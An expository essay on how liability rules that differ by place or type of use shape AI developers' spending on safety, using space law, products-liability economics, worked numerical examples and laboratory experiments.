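# How location-dependent liability rules change developers' incentives to invest in AI safety

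## How legal liability can depend on where harm happens

Liability law determines who pays when one party's activity injures another. It compensates victims and gives people who run risky activities a financial reason to prevent harm. Usually the same rule applies wherever an activity does damage, but sometimes the rule varies by place, country or kind of use, so a firm faces two standards of liability for the same activity. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face this more than most, since a single model can serve a hospital in one country and an advertising agency in another. If only the hospital's country makes the developer pay for every injury, the developer might make the whole model safer, add safeguards for that country alone, or stop selling to hospitals there.

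Space law has a clear example. Suppose a dead satellite falls out of orbit and a piece of it goes through the roof of a house abroad. Under the 1972 Liability Convention (reprinted in United Nations, 2008), the state that launched the satellite owes compensation, and the homeowner's government has to show only that the satellite caused the damage. Now suppose the same satellite, with the same owner and upkeep, had instead hit another country's satellite in orbit. The launching state would pay only if the collision was its fault, or the fault of people for whom it is responsible. Fritz (2026), in *Who Is Liable When Things Go Wrong in Outer Space?*, a law-firm guide to the treaty, calls this distinction "the organising principle of the entire system".

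### The basic terms

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. For example, a company that cracks a neighbour's foundations while blasting rock for a tunnel must pay for the damage even if its crew made no mistake. The space treaty imposes "absolute liability" for harm on the ground, which means strict liability with very few defences. Under fault-based liability, the injurer pays only if someone shows that it took less care than the law requires. The main form is negligence, which determines whether an American driver who hits a cyclist must pay.

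Strict liability and negligence can both apply to the same kind of goods. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) describes the American pattern, in which strict liability covers claims about a single defective item, such as a bottle of soda with a mouse in it, and negligence covers claims about the design of a whole product line, such as the Ford Pinto's fuel tank.

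Precaution, or care, is spending or effort that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as replacing an old crane with a safer one. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) uses the crane example to illustrate a weakness of the negligence rule. A construction firm may keep the old crane because it knows that a victim would struggle to prove the need for a new one. Under strict liability, the firm cannot rely on this, because it pays for a crane accident whatever the victim can prove. Much of the safety work inside an AI company is probably also hard for outsiders to assess. They can read a published usage policy, but can hardly tell whether another month of testing was needed.

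The liability rule that applies to a harm can depend on the setting, meaning the place, jurisdiction or context of use. A shared precaution, such as safety training built into an AI model, lowers harm in every setting. A setting-specific precaution, such as a filter that a company switches on for a single country, lowers harm in only one. If most precaution is shared, a strict rule in one setting also protects people in settings with a weaker rule.

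A party's activity level is how much of a risky activity it carries on, as distinct from how carefully it does so. Examples are the number of miles someone drives or, for harm that comes through a product, the number of units sold. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) explains why negligence and strict liability affect activity levels differently. Suppose an operator spends $3 per trip on proper care, and each trip still causes an average of $5 of harm. Under negligence, the operator never pays the $5, so a trip worth $6 looks profitable even though its full cost is $8. Under strict liability, the operator bears the whole $8 and doesn't take the trip. Courts applying negligence could in principle also rule on how many trips were reasonable, but they would need to know what each trip was worth, and they generally do not try.

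All of this assumes that the injurer can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines injurers who are judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to cover the harm they may cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment exactly like a $30,000 one. Seven-tenths of this person's premium for full insurance would pay for losses they would never have borne, so many people in this position will rationally buy less cover or none. Having too few assets also weakens the incentive to take care more under strict liability than under negligence, because proper care defeats a negligence claim but only makes a strict liability claim less likely. In Shavell's model, injurers within a certain range of low wealth therefore take more care under negligence. For thinly funded firms, the setting with strict liability need not be the one where they take the most care.

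A liability cap, a limit on what the liable party must pay, can put a rich firm in much the same position. Under a $1 billion cap, a $5 billion accident costs the firm no more than a $1 billion one. Channelling places all liability for an accident on one named party, so the victims of a reactor accident claim against the plant's operator and not against whoever supplied the valve. Space law has a looser version, in which victims' governments claim against the launching state, or states if several share a launch. Fritz explains that the launching state can usually recover the money from the private operator and often requires the operator to insure.

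### Four things a split can turn on

A split regime is a body of law that applies different liability rules to the same activity in different settings. The phrase "where harm happens" describes the division between settings only loosely and could mean at least four things.

One relevant location is the place where the damage occurs, as with the satellite. Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, points out that the rule also depends on what the satellite hits. An aircraft in flight gets the same protection as a house on the ground.

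Liability can instead depend on where the conduct happens. Copyright in AI training is one example, although the harm there is not an accident. Developers train models on large collections of text and images, much of it under copyright, and they can choose the country where they do so. *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI* (2025), a post on the blog of the European Association of Private International Law (EAPIL), concludes that policy makers would need new ideas to extend European Union (EU) copyright law to training done outside the EU. If so, two developers selling the same service to the same Europeans could have different copyright obligations because they trained their models in different countries.

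Which country's courts hear a case and which country's law they apply are separate questions. For most accidents, courts in the EU start from the law of the place of injury, but if both parties live in the same country, they apply that country's law instead. Cases about defective products follow a more complicated sequence of rules. Some member states also belong to older treaties with different tests, so French and German judges may use different rules to pick the governing law after a crash connected only with France and Germany. For defective AI, Fossati's *AI Systems and Product Liability in the EU* adds that the EU's common rules on which court may hear a claim generally cover only defendants established in a member state. Each member state applies its own jurisdiction rules to claims against an American or Chinese developer.

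The last possibility is that liability depends on the type of use. In October 2020 the European Parliament recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems and fault-based liability for operators of all others, but the plan never became law. American courts have long drawn a similar line, generally reserving strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Blasting therefore falls under strict liability, while driving and hunting do not. The line is not firm, and Shavell notes that courts have classed pesticide spraying both ways.

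With AI, the four can easily lead to different results for one injury. Suppose a developer (the firm that trains and supplies an AI model) trains its model in country A, where victims must prove fault. A cloud company runs the model on servers in country B, whose law caps damages. A clinic in country C is the deployer, meaning the body that uses the model in a particular setting. The clinic uses the model to advise patients on doses, and the advice poisons one of them. Country C has strict liability for medical uses of AI and a fault rule for all other uses.

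A rule based on where the damage occurred points to C. A rule based on where the conduct occurred points to A if the fault was in the training, to B if it was in how the model ran, and perhaps to C if the clinic set the model up badly. The patient can most easily sue the clinic at home, but the developer probably has more money. If the patient sued the developer in A, the court would have to decide whether to take the case and then which country's law to apply, which might well be C's. The type of use matters only if the court applies C's law, because neither A nor B has separate rules for medicine.

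Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a Southeast Asian firm builds a medical chatbot on an openly available American model and the chatbot gives out false health information. The local firm's liability is relatively clear, but according to Tran, the American developer's is unsettled. In a real dispute, an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated the mayor in a bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but it immediately raised the questions of which court would hear it and which law would apply. This uncertainty matters as much for incentives as the eventual answer does, because a developer sets its safety budget before release and has to guess which mixture of rules it will face.

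### Why lawmakers split the rule

The most common reason given is that bystanders cannot protect themselves and fellow operators can. Dembling, who had served in the American delegation that helped draft the earlier space treaties, made a version of this argument in *A Liability Treaty for Outer Space Activities* (1970). He argued that the state that gets the main benefits of a launch should bear the risks it imposes on everyone else, whereas two states with satellites in orbit have each accepted roughly the same risk. He also thought strict liability between those two states would produce odd results. If a $500 million satellite and a $50 million one destroy each other and each owner owes the other in full, the owner of the expensive one receives $450 million more than it pays, even if nobody has shown that the other owner was at fault. The 1910 convention on collisions between ships had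 already avoided this problem by making the party at fault pay and leaving each owner to bear its own losses from accidents.

A victim who always receives full compensation has no financial reason to be careful. A strict liability rule can address this with a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing. Shavell's 2005 survey shows that with this defence both sides take proper care. However, the defence does not limit the victim's level of activity. A careful satellite owner whose losses someone else always covers will put up too many satellites. No rule based only on care gets the activity of both sides right, so the choice of rule depends on whose activity most needs restraining. For a falling satellite that is clearly the launcher's, since people on the ground will not stop living in houses to avoid the risk. For damage in orbit, it could be either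 side's.

Legal theorists have a related argument, associated with George Fletcher, that strict liability suits one-sided risks but not risks that people impose on each other. Shavell is not persuaded, and he objects more generally to exempting an activity from strict liability because many people engage in it. If strict liability is right when only one person in town does something dangerous, it is hard to see why it becomes wrong when the neighbours start doing it too. But Shavell does not propose strict liability for collisions between drivers, which are the closest road equivalent to collisions between satellites.

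Another reason offered for strict liability on the ground and fault liability in orbit is that fault is easier to prove in some places than in others. To prove fault, a homeowner's government would have to work out which component of a foreign spacecraft failed and why, from data that the launching state may be legally unable to release. It would then have to persuade a tribunal that the failure was unreasonable, in a field with few comparable cases. Dembling thought that burden prohibitive, which is a good argument for strict liability on the ground but a weak one for a different rule in orbit. Pedrazzi observes that there are no clear standards of diligence in outer space, so fault is hard to prove there too, especially where debris is involved. The same doubt applies to AI. Fossati describes how the opacity of AI systems makes it difficult for an injured person to prove what caused the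 damage, but a model is just as opaque wherever it is used. That difficulty supports different rules for hospitals and advertising agencies only if one of them keeps much better records of what the model did.

Lawmakers also split the liability rule to protect a young industry. They worry that strict liability will discourage useful activity, and a fault rule or a cap reduces what firms owe early on. The nuclear conventions of the 1960s combined strict liability with caps on what operators would pay. Shavell regards this argument for protection as mistaken, and the reasoning about activity levels suggests why. If an activity is unprofitable once firms pay for the harm it does, then on the face of it there is too much of it. The best reply is that some new technologies bring large benefits to people who never pay the firm, so making the firm pay for all the harm would discourage too much activity.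 It is disputable whether AI is such a technology. Tran doubts that the case for spending public money on vaccine injuries applies to technologies that do not clearly produce public goods, and a liability shield is also a subsidy, paid for by the victims. Protecting a young industry is also the easiest of these reasons to abuse, because nearly any industry can call itself young.

### How a split could change behaviour

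Whether a split does harm depends on three things that theory alone cannot settle: whether precaution falls, either in the setting with the weaker rule or everywhere; whether insurance adapts; and whether risk moves. An insurer can maintain the pressure to take precautions if it can observe how careful its customer is and set premiums accordingly, but it may weaken that pressure if it cannot. Risk displacement is the movement of risky activity to a setting, firm or legal entity that faces less liability, as when a company puts its most dangerous work into a subsidiary with no assets. A split could make every remaining operator more careful and still do no good if the dangerous work has moved elsewhere.

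The evidence is uneven. Given assumptions about what a developer knows and owns, economic models can show the direction of a rule's effect on it, but not the size. Laboratory tests put people under the same rules with small but real stakes. Studies of suppliers that sell in many jurisdictions are closer to the AI developer's situation, because they can show whether a stricter rule in one market changes what a firm does in all of them. In space and nuclear law, lawmakers and insurers have decades of experience with split rules but very few accidents to learn from. According to Pedrazzi, states had brought only one claim under the Liability Convention by 2008. Tanker records are better suited to statistical analysis, because spills are frequent enough to compare over time and ships have traceable owners. Comparisons of American states with strict and fault-based rules are probably the closest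 thing to a real-world experiment, although states that chose different rules may differ in other ways. For AI itself, contracts, product restrictions and insurance policies can show what developers and insurers are doing about liability now, but not yet whether fewer people get hurt.

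## What models and laboratory tests predict for one developer under two rules

An AI agent, meaning a model that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, can fall under two liability rules even within the United States. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that software has features of both a product and a service. Courts usually apply strict liability to products but ask whether a service provider took reasonable care. Economists' standard model of accidents covers an injurer who faces one rule, and it extends fairly easily to a developer who faces two.

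### Care and activity in Shavell's model

Let x be what a developer spends on care in a year, D the damage an accident would do, and p(x) the probability of an accident. The probability falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less. Society bears x + p(x)D, the spending on care plus the expected harm. Shavell's 2005 survey uses x* for the level of care that minimises this sum. At x*, the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by one dollar.

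Under strict liability, the developer pays for every accident, so its own bill is also x + p(x)D and it chooses x* on its own. Under negligence, a court has to work out x* and compare it with what the developer spent. If the court gets this right, a developer that spends x* owes nothing, while one that spends less also pays for the accidents, which brings its total bill to more than x* + p(x*)D. The developer therefore spends x* and no more, because extra care would save it nothing. Care is the same under both rules, a result that Shavell credits to a 1973 article by Brown.

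Strict liability and negligence lead to the same care but different amounts of activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, added the activity level to the model. A careful developer pays x* + p(x*)D for each unit of activity under strict liability but only x* under negligence, so it does too much of the activity under negligence. The excess depends on p(x*)D, the harm that remains after proper care. If proper care makes a use of AI almost harmless, developers will supply about the same amount of it under either rule. The rule affects supply much more for uses that stay dangerous even with proper care.

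Under strict liability, courts only need to measure the harm. Under negligence, they must also observe the level of care, x, and calculate the optimal level, x*, and the model assumes they can. In practice, courts can't observe some precautions, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which is Shavell's example. The legal standard therefore can't include them, and the negligence rule does little to encourage them. A developer under this rule has reason to favour precautions that leave a record over those that don't.

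Sometimes nobody knows in advance where the court will set the standard of care. Daughety and Reinganum cite a 1986 model by Craswell and Calfee in which negligence with an uncertain standard resembles strict liability. The developer can no longer be sure of avoiding liability by taking enough care, so it uses care to reduce the damages it expects to pay. But victims will sometimes lose their cases, so on average the developer pays for only part of the harm.

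Small claims can create a similar gap even under strict liability. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident costs the victim $100, a lawsuit costs $200, and $1 of care would cut the chance of the accident from 100% to 1%. No victim sues, so the injurer spends nothing on care and society loses $100. If the injurer had expected a lawsuit, it would have spent the $1, and the total expected cost, including legal costs, would have been $4. A strict liability rule for chatbots might have little effect on harms that cost each user $100, unless users can sue as a group.

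Victims can often take precautions too. If they spend y on their own care, the aim is to minimise x + y + p(x, y)D. Strict liability then needs its defence of contributory negligence, and a court applying that defence must calculate the proper care for victims, which depends on how the two kinds of care interact. Strict liability therefore loses some of its advantage in simplicity when users can check an AI system's output themselves. Shavell also mentions a scheme that would lead both injurers and victims to choose the right levels of care and activity, in which injurers pay the state for the harm and victims receive no compensation.

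### One developer in two settings

Suppose a developer sells the same model in setting A and setting B. In each setting, the expected harm is 100/(1+x) million dollars a year, where x is how many million dollars the developer spends on care there. The expected harm is $100 million if the developer spends nothing on care and $20 million if it spends $4 million. Setting A has strict liability. Setting B has a fault rule, but fault is so hard to prove that the developer pays for only 20% of the harm.

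The first case is a developer whose precautions are all setting-specific. In A, it spends 9 on precautions and pays for the remaining harm of 10, for a total of 19, which is the lowest possible. In B, it pays for only a fifth of the harm, so it spends just 3.5 on precautions and leaves harm of 22.4. It pays 4.5 in damages, which brings its total to 7.9. The full cost to society in B, counting precautions and all harm, is 25.8. Compared with A, B costs the developer about 11 less and society about 7 more.

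The 20% figure assumes that the chance of paying does not depend on how careful the developer was. If victims can prove fault more easily against a careless developer than against an average one, the developer has an extra reason to take care and will spend more than 3.5.

If the precaution is shared, so that one sum x protects people in both settings, the developer's liability is 100/(1+x) in A plus 20/(1+x) in B, and it spends about 10. The harm is then 9.1 in each setting, whereas B's law alone would have left people there with harm of 22.4. The developer still spends too little, because it ignores most of the benefit in B. The best amount would be 13.1, which would reduce the harm to 7.1 in each setting. But the waste is only 0.9 a year, compared with 6.8 when all precautions were setting-specific.

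This protection depends on the developer staying in A. Serving both settings costs it 20.9, while serving B alone would cost 7.9. If its business in A brings in less than the difference of 13, it will leave, and its spending on care will drop to 3.5. The harm in B then rises from 9.1 to 22.4, even though B's law has not changed. A strict rule in one place can therefore protect people elsewhere or expose them to more harm, depending on whether the developer stays in the strict market.

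Most developers can probably buy both shared and local precautions, and their choice depends largely on relative prices. If a dollar spent on a filter for A does no more for A than a dollar of shared precaution, the developer buys only the shared kind, which also lowers its liability in B. Once the filter is more than 1.2 times as effective per dollar, the developer starts replacing some shared precaution with the filter. With a filter twice as effective, it spends 5.3 on shared precaution and 3.9 on the filter. The harm in A falls to 7.1, but the harm in B rises to 15.8. The developer saves 1.4 a year, while society loses 3.9. Cheap local safeguards can therefore make people in the setting with weaker liability worse off under a split regime. How much AI safety work is shared is an empirical question.

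If B's courts applied negligence perfectly and all precautions were again setting-specific, the developer would spend 9 on precautions in each setting, and the harm would be 10 in each. The developer would pay 19 in A, where it also pays for the harm, but only 9 in B, where a careful developer owes no damages. The gap in care would close, but the gap in the developer's costs would shrink only from 11 to 10.

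Suppose a developer has enough staff for only one launch, which would earn 22 in A or 15 in B before any spending on care or damages. After those costs, the developer would make 3 in A or 6 in B, so it launches in B. Counting the harm to victims, the launch is worth minus 4 to society in B, but would have been worth 3 in A. The activity has moved to the wrong place even though everyone involved has taken proper care.

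| Case ($ millions a year) | Spending on care | Harm in A | Harm in B | Developer pays | Society bears | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting-specific, B charges 20% | 9 in A, 3.5 in B | 10 | 22.4 | 26.9 | 44.8 | 38 |
| Shared, B charges 20% | 10 for both | 9.1 | 9.1 | 20.9 | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Shared plus a cheap filter for A, B charges 20% | 5.3 for both, 3.9 in A | 7.1 | 15.8 | 19.5 | 32.1 | 27.3 |
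| Setting-specific, B applies negligence perfectly | 9 in each | 10 | 10 | 28 | 38 | 38 |

"Perfectly" is also harder to define when precaution is shared. A court in B that considers only people in B would set the standard at 9, and the developer would spend 9, slightly less than the 10 it spent when fault was nearly impossible to prove. To reach the right figure of 13.1, the court would also have to count the benefit to people in A, and it is unclear why a judge in one country would do that for residents of another.

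### A developer that cannot pay

So far we have assumed that the developer can pay whatever it owes. Now suppose that the expected harm comes from one possible accident, which would do $1 billion of damage and has a yearly probability of 0.1/(1+x), where x is spending on care in millions of dollars. The developer operates in A through a subsidiary with assets of $200 million. The subsidiary can lose at most a fifth of the damage, so its expected liability is $20 million/(1+x), the same as the developer's in B. It spends $3.5 million on care, which leaves expected harm of $22.4 million a year. Strict liability in A therefore gives this firm no more incentive to take care than a fault rule that victims can hardly use.

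Shavell's 1986 paper calculates how a firm's care varies with its assets under each rule. With the numbers above, a strictly liable firm takes no care if it has less than $10 million. Care then rises gradually with assets and reaches the proper level of 9 only when they match the full $1 billion of harm. Under a perfectly applied negligence rule, care jumps to 9 once assets reach $250 million. A firm with $500 million therefore spends 9 under negligence and 6.1 under strict liability. Below $250 million, the firm takes the same inadequate care under both rules, because being negligent costs it less than complying.

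Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, if care costs money, firms that cannot pay damages in full take more care under strict liability than under negligence, the reverse of Shavell's result. If an accident would bankrupt a strictly liable firm, the firm would have lost some of the money it spends on care anyway, so care is effectively cheaper. A firm that meets the negligence standard keeps whatever it doesn't spend on care, so it gets no such discount.

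AI developers mostly pay for care with money, in salaries and computing time, so the objection applies to them. But the discount is only as large as the chance of the accident, about 2% for the subsidiary above, which is far too small to reverse Shavell's conclusion. That conclusion seems more reliable for rare disasters, where a firm's assets are most likely to fall short.

Compulsory insurance could restore or remove the subsidiary's incentive to take care, depending on whether the insurer can observe its precautions. If the subsidiary must buy full cover and the insurer can observe them, its premium is 100/(1+x) and it goes back to spending 9. If the insurer cannot, the premium stays the same whatever the subsidiary spends, so it spends nothing and the expected harm is 100, compared with 22.4 without insurance. Shavell makes the same point about an electric utility worth $200 million that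 must carry a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. Without insurance, the utility would at least risk losing its own $200 million. Most insurers would see some of a customer's precautions, so the expected harm would probably fall between 10 and 100.

Lawmakers have other remedies, each with a weakness. They can make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary causes, which works if the parent has assets at stake and controls what the subsidiary does. They can require a minimum level of assets, but this shuts out firms that should be allowed to operate. In Shavell's illustration, a chemical plant might cause losses of several million dollars, but its expected losses are only $100,000 because an accident is unlikely. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude owners who could easily afford the $100,000. Regulators can also require specific precautions. Firms then take more care but still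 do too much of the risky activity, because those that follow the regulations do not pay for the harm that remains.

### What people did in the laboratory

Experiments can check whether people respond to liability rules as the model predicts. In an early experiment, *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990), subjects chose how much care to take over 35 rounds. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) reports that under negligence, with the legal standard at or near the best level, subjects met the standard and kept meeting it. Under strict liability they spent too much on care at first and too little by the end, so the two rules did not produce the same care. However, nobody in the room suffered from an accident, and the subjects were risking money that the experimenters had given them.

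Angelova and colleagues changed both of these features. They ran six sessions of 32 students at the University of Jena. The students added up two-digit numbers for five minutes, and the best 30 in each session earned a stake and went on. Each of them made the firm's decisions with 40 tokens, worth about €6.70. In every round a student could spend one token to cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. The students played five rounds, then played all five again. If an accident happened, another student lost all their tokens, which was 30 in half the sessions and 50 in the rest. Two sessions had no liability, two had strict liability and two had negligence.

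The model predicts that nobody will pay for the precaution without liability and that everybody will under either rule. The students bought it 50% of the time without liability, 66% under strict liability and 70% under negligence. The difference between the two rules was small enough to be chance, which is consistent with the model. But liability raised care by only 16 to 20 percentage points, where the model predicts 100. Many students paid to protect a stranger when they weren't liable, and many didn't buy the precaution even when they risked having to pay for the harm. Students who called themselves more selfish took less care without liability, so the rules seem to have worked mainly on them.

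In the same experiment, students took about as much care when the victim held 50 tokens, which the firm could never pay in full, as when the victim held 30. This doesn't show that insolvency is harmless, because the model predicted no difference for students with as much to lose as these had. Under strict liability, the precaution is worth paying one token for if a student has at least 25 tokens to lose, since it lowers the chance of losing them by four percentage points. Under negligence the threshold is 20, because the precaution removes the entire 5% risk. No student had fewer than 35. A test of Shavell's prediction would need subjects with around 22 tokens, who should take care under negligence but not under strict liability.

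*Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules* (Jacob, Lambert and Garcia, 2022) did find an effect using a different design, in which two firms jointly cause a harm and can each invest to reduce its size. Firms that could not pay their full share invested too little, and the better way of dividing liability depended on the two firms' relative solvency.

Victims could do nothing in all of these designs, but Mittlaender's *Retaliation, Remedies, and Torts* let them punish the injurer. In Prague in January 2019, 168 subjects played as injurers or victims, each under no liability, strict liability or negligence. An accident happened half the time, and the injurer could spend points beforehand to reduce the loss. The best amount to spend was 20 points. The victim could then spend points to punish the injurer, who lost four points for each point the victim spent. Each subject played one round with one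 partner and then 19 rounds with another.

| Rule | Average care, single game | Average care, repeated game | Average spent on punishment, repeated game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 13.2 | 17.9 | 9.0 |
| Negligence | 23.0 | 25.4 | 6.8 |
| Strict liability | 19.3 | 19.9 | 3.1 |

Strict liability produced almost exactly the right level of care. Under negligence, injurers took more care than the legal standard of 20, though the excess was statistically clear only in the repeated game, not the single one. Mittlaender's explanation is that a careful injurer's victim receives nothing and is angry about it, so injurers take extra care to avoid revenge. Without liability, care in the repeated game was 17.9, close enough to the level under strict liability that the difference could be chance. Victims who could retaliate brought about most of the care that the law would have, though they paid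 a good deal to do it.

Weak rules may also influence people through their sense of obligation. *Laws and Norms* (Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, 2019) compared no law, strict liability and negligence when participants could gain at a stranger's expense. Enforcement was either complete or too weak to deter anyone who cared only about money. The paper reports that both rules made people more considerate, strict liability apparently more so. If the same holds for firms, a fault rule that charges only 20% of the harm might achieve somewhat more than the calculation for setting B suggests.

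None of these experiments appears to have put one person under two rules at once. Angelova and colleagues and Mittlaender both assigned each subject a single rule and compared groups. Those comparisons show how care differs between people under different rules, but not how one decision-maker subject to both rules would spend a single budget. An experiment could test this by giving each subject two strangers to protect under different rules and selling precautions that help one stranger or both. It would cost little more than the studies above. It should also let subjects choose how much risky activity to undertake, and where, because the existing experiments did not test the prediction that activity moves to the cheaper setting.

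The Jena experiment can show whether people follow the logic of a rule when the facts are plain, because the students knew both accident probabilities exactly and had an on-screen calculator to combine them. No AI developer knows its p(x), and Gabison and Xian note that AI providers cannot anticipate how customers will use their systems. The students earned an average of €8.65 for an hour, so generosity cost them little. A company with shareholders may well be less generous when a precaution costs millions, and it can hire lawyers and actuaries to calculate what the students guessed at. Both differences suggest that firms would respond to liability more strongly than the students did, though this is a guess. The laboratory results support the direction of the model's predictions about care, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect on a developer.

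### How much safety would firms supply without liability?

Only conscience motivated the Jena students who paid for the precaution without liability, while the injurers in Prague also had to worry about revenge. Firms have to worry about customers and regulators. A firm whose product injures people loses sales, and many products must meet safety regulations. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that these pressures already supply much of the incentive for safety, so liability should get credit only for the safety it adds. Studies of widely sold products have found no measurable gain in safety from product liability, and each dollar that reaches a victim costs more than a dollar in legal expenses. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the case for liability to customers is weak for many widely sold products, although they do not ask courts or legislatures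 to change the law at once.

In Daughety and Reinganum's theory, buyers who can see how safe a product is subtract the harm they expect to bear from what they will pay. The seller then loses through a lower price whatever it saves in damages, so it takes proper care even with no liability. In the two-setting example, suppose the victims in B are the developer's own customers and know enough to subtract half of their uncompensated losses from the price they will pay. The developer now bears 60% of the cost of the harm instead of 20%, so it spends 6.7 on care in B, and the harm falls from 22.4 to 12.9. A partly informed market therefore removes most of the difference between the two settings. If the victims are strangers, the price does not change and the harm stays at 22.4.

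The weakness is that customers may know too little about a product's risks. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, gives the example of an unsafe product that raises the risk of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Customers would need a very long time to notice this from their own experience, and some injuries take years to appear. Even well-informed customers may undervalue safety if their health insurance pays for the injury, because insurers rarely adjust premiums for the products people buy. Users of an AI system are probably less able to judge its safety than most customers, since they may never learn that the advice they got was bad.

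Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability to strangers is different. Fishermen whose waters an oil company pollutes could not noticeably reduce its sales by buying less from it. In a 2010 reply, Goldberg and Zipursky objected that the line between customers and strangers is hard to draw. Daughety and Reinganum report Goldberg and Zipursky's example of a smoker whose family breathes the smoke at home. The family members did not buy the cigarettes but live with someone who did, so it is unclear whether they count as customers or strangers. AI has many similar cases. A patient whose doctor consults a model is not the developer's customer, and neither is someone about whom a chatbot spreads a false story, though either might also subscribe to the same service.

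The objection is strong against a rule that would make firms liable only to strangers, because courts would first have to decide which victims were strangers. It is weaker against the claim that liability adds little where markets and regulators are strong. That claim depends on the facts of each market, and the evidence for it comes from products such as drugs and cars, which have had specialised regulators for decades. Regulation also doesn't solve the problem of activity. If a regulator in B ordered the developer to spend 9 on care, people in B would be as safe as people in A, but the developer would still pay 19 in A and only 11 in B, where victims recover a fifth of the harm.

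## How liability divides between a supplier and the firms that use its product

An AI developer usually reaches the public through deployers, such as clinics and banks. If a deployer's service injures someone, local law affects how much the developer and the deployer each pay. A strict rule for developers in one country can therefore reduce the liability of that country's deployers, who may respond by using the model more.

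Drug companies and doctors are in a similar position. A drug company sells the same pill in every American state, while a doctor practises in the state that issued the licence, and states differ in how much the company and the doctor each pay when a drug injures a patient. In *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability*, Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2014) modelled this situation, with each state as a jurisdiction, and tested the model on prescriptions.

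### One price for many jurisdictions

Suppose each unit of a product costs c to make and causes expected harm h. In each state the supplier pays some share of that harm, and the local buyer (the doctor, or a clinic using an AI model) pays the rest. The supplier charges one price everywhere. If competition holds its profit to zero, the price equals c plus the liability it expects on an average unit, which is h times its average share across all states, weighted by sales. The local buyer pays for harm once through this price and again when victims sue it. Its full cost per unit is:

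c + h × average share + h × (1 − local share) = c + h(1 + average share − local share)

If every state has the same law, the two shares are equal and cancel out. The buyer's full cost is then c + h however the law divides the liability, because the supplier passes whatever it owes on to the buyer through the price. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* likens this pass-through to an insurance policy that buyers purchase along with the product.

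The cancellation fails when a state's law differs from the average. If the harm is 100 and the supplier's average share of liability is 0.5, the price includes 50 for liability. In a state where the supplier's share is 0.8, the buyer's own liability is only 20. The buyer therefore faces 70 of the 100 and will use the product in some cases where the benefit is smaller than the cost and harm together.

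| Supplier's share in this state | Liability included in the price | Buyer's own liability | Harm the buyer pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 20 | 70 |

When a state raises the supplier's share of liability, its buyers get a discount that buyers in other states pay for. Suppose expected harm is 100 per sale, the supplier's share starts at 0.5 in every state, and a state with a quarter of all sales raises it to 0.8. The average share rises to 0.575, which adds 57.5 to the uniform price. Buyers in that state now bear 77.5 (57.5 through the price and 20 in liability), down from 100. Buyers everywhere else bear 107.5, although their own law has not changed. A tiny state would have cut its buyers' burden by the full 30 instead of 22.5. A market as large as the EU would therefore distort its own buyers' choices less than a small country would,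 but much of the effect would remain.

State politicians have a reason to shift liability from doctors and shops to manufacturers, since the doctors and shops are local and the manufacturers often are not. Helland and colleagues count 22 states that reduced liability for local retailers but not for manufacturers, and nearly 30 that capped what doctors owe for malpractice. If every state shifted the same amount of liability to suppliers, suppliers' average liability across states would rise by that amount and the distortion would disappear.

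In the main version of the model, the supplier cannot make its product safer and can only disclose its dangers. This reflects American drug law, under which courts regard drugs as unavoidably unsafe and hold companies liable mostly for failing to warn. AI developers have more control over the safety of their products. In an appendix, Helland and colleagues consider a supplier that can invest in safety, and find that it invests according to its average share of liability. One state's law therefore changes the product's safety only in proportion to that state's sales.

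Suppose the harm per unit is 100/(1+s), as in the two-setting example, where s is now the supplier's spending on each unit. When the supplier's average share of liability is 0.5, it spends 6.1 and the harm is 14.1. If a state with 5% of sales then makes the supplier pay for all harm there, the supplier spends 6.2 and the harm falls to 13.8, but the amount local buyers pay for harm drops from 14.1 to 7.2. If they respond by using about 2.5% more of the product, total harm in the state returns to its original level, and any larger increase leaves the state worse off than before. If every state had made the same change, the supplier would have spent 9, the harm would have been 10, and buyers would have paid for all of it through the price.

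Full supplier liability everywhere gives the best result in that appendix, but only because buyers there affect safety solely through how much of the product they use. A clinic also decides how to configure a model and whether a nurse checks its advice. If the developer paid for all the harm, the clinic would have less reason to configure the model carefully or have a nurse check its advice.

### Which assumptions fit AI

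The formula applies only if the supplier sells one product at one price. Drug companies roughly do this, because traders could buy pills in a cheaper state and resell them elsewhere, and because a few large intermediaries negotiate prices for most insurance plans. In AI, the one-product assumption fits shared precautions such as safety training, but not filters built for a particular setting. The one-price assumption fits a published rate per token (the small unit of text by which developers charge) better than a contract negotiated with a hospital chain. If the developer can charge more where its liability is higher, each buyer pays for its own state's liability and the distortion disappears.

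The model also assumes that harm does not affect demand for the final service. That seems right for patients who never learn which AI system their doctor consulted, but it is less convincing for a programmer who uses a coding assistant every day and sees it fail. The model further assumes that the supplier knows the product's dangers and the local buyer has to infer them from what the supplier discloses, which is probably true for most small deployers.

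The assumption that suppliers compete fits least well, for both drugs and AI. A supplier with market power passes on only part of its liability, so the price would include less of it than the formula implies. Helland and colleagues find that their result has the same direction when the supplier is a monopolist.

### What happened to prescriptions

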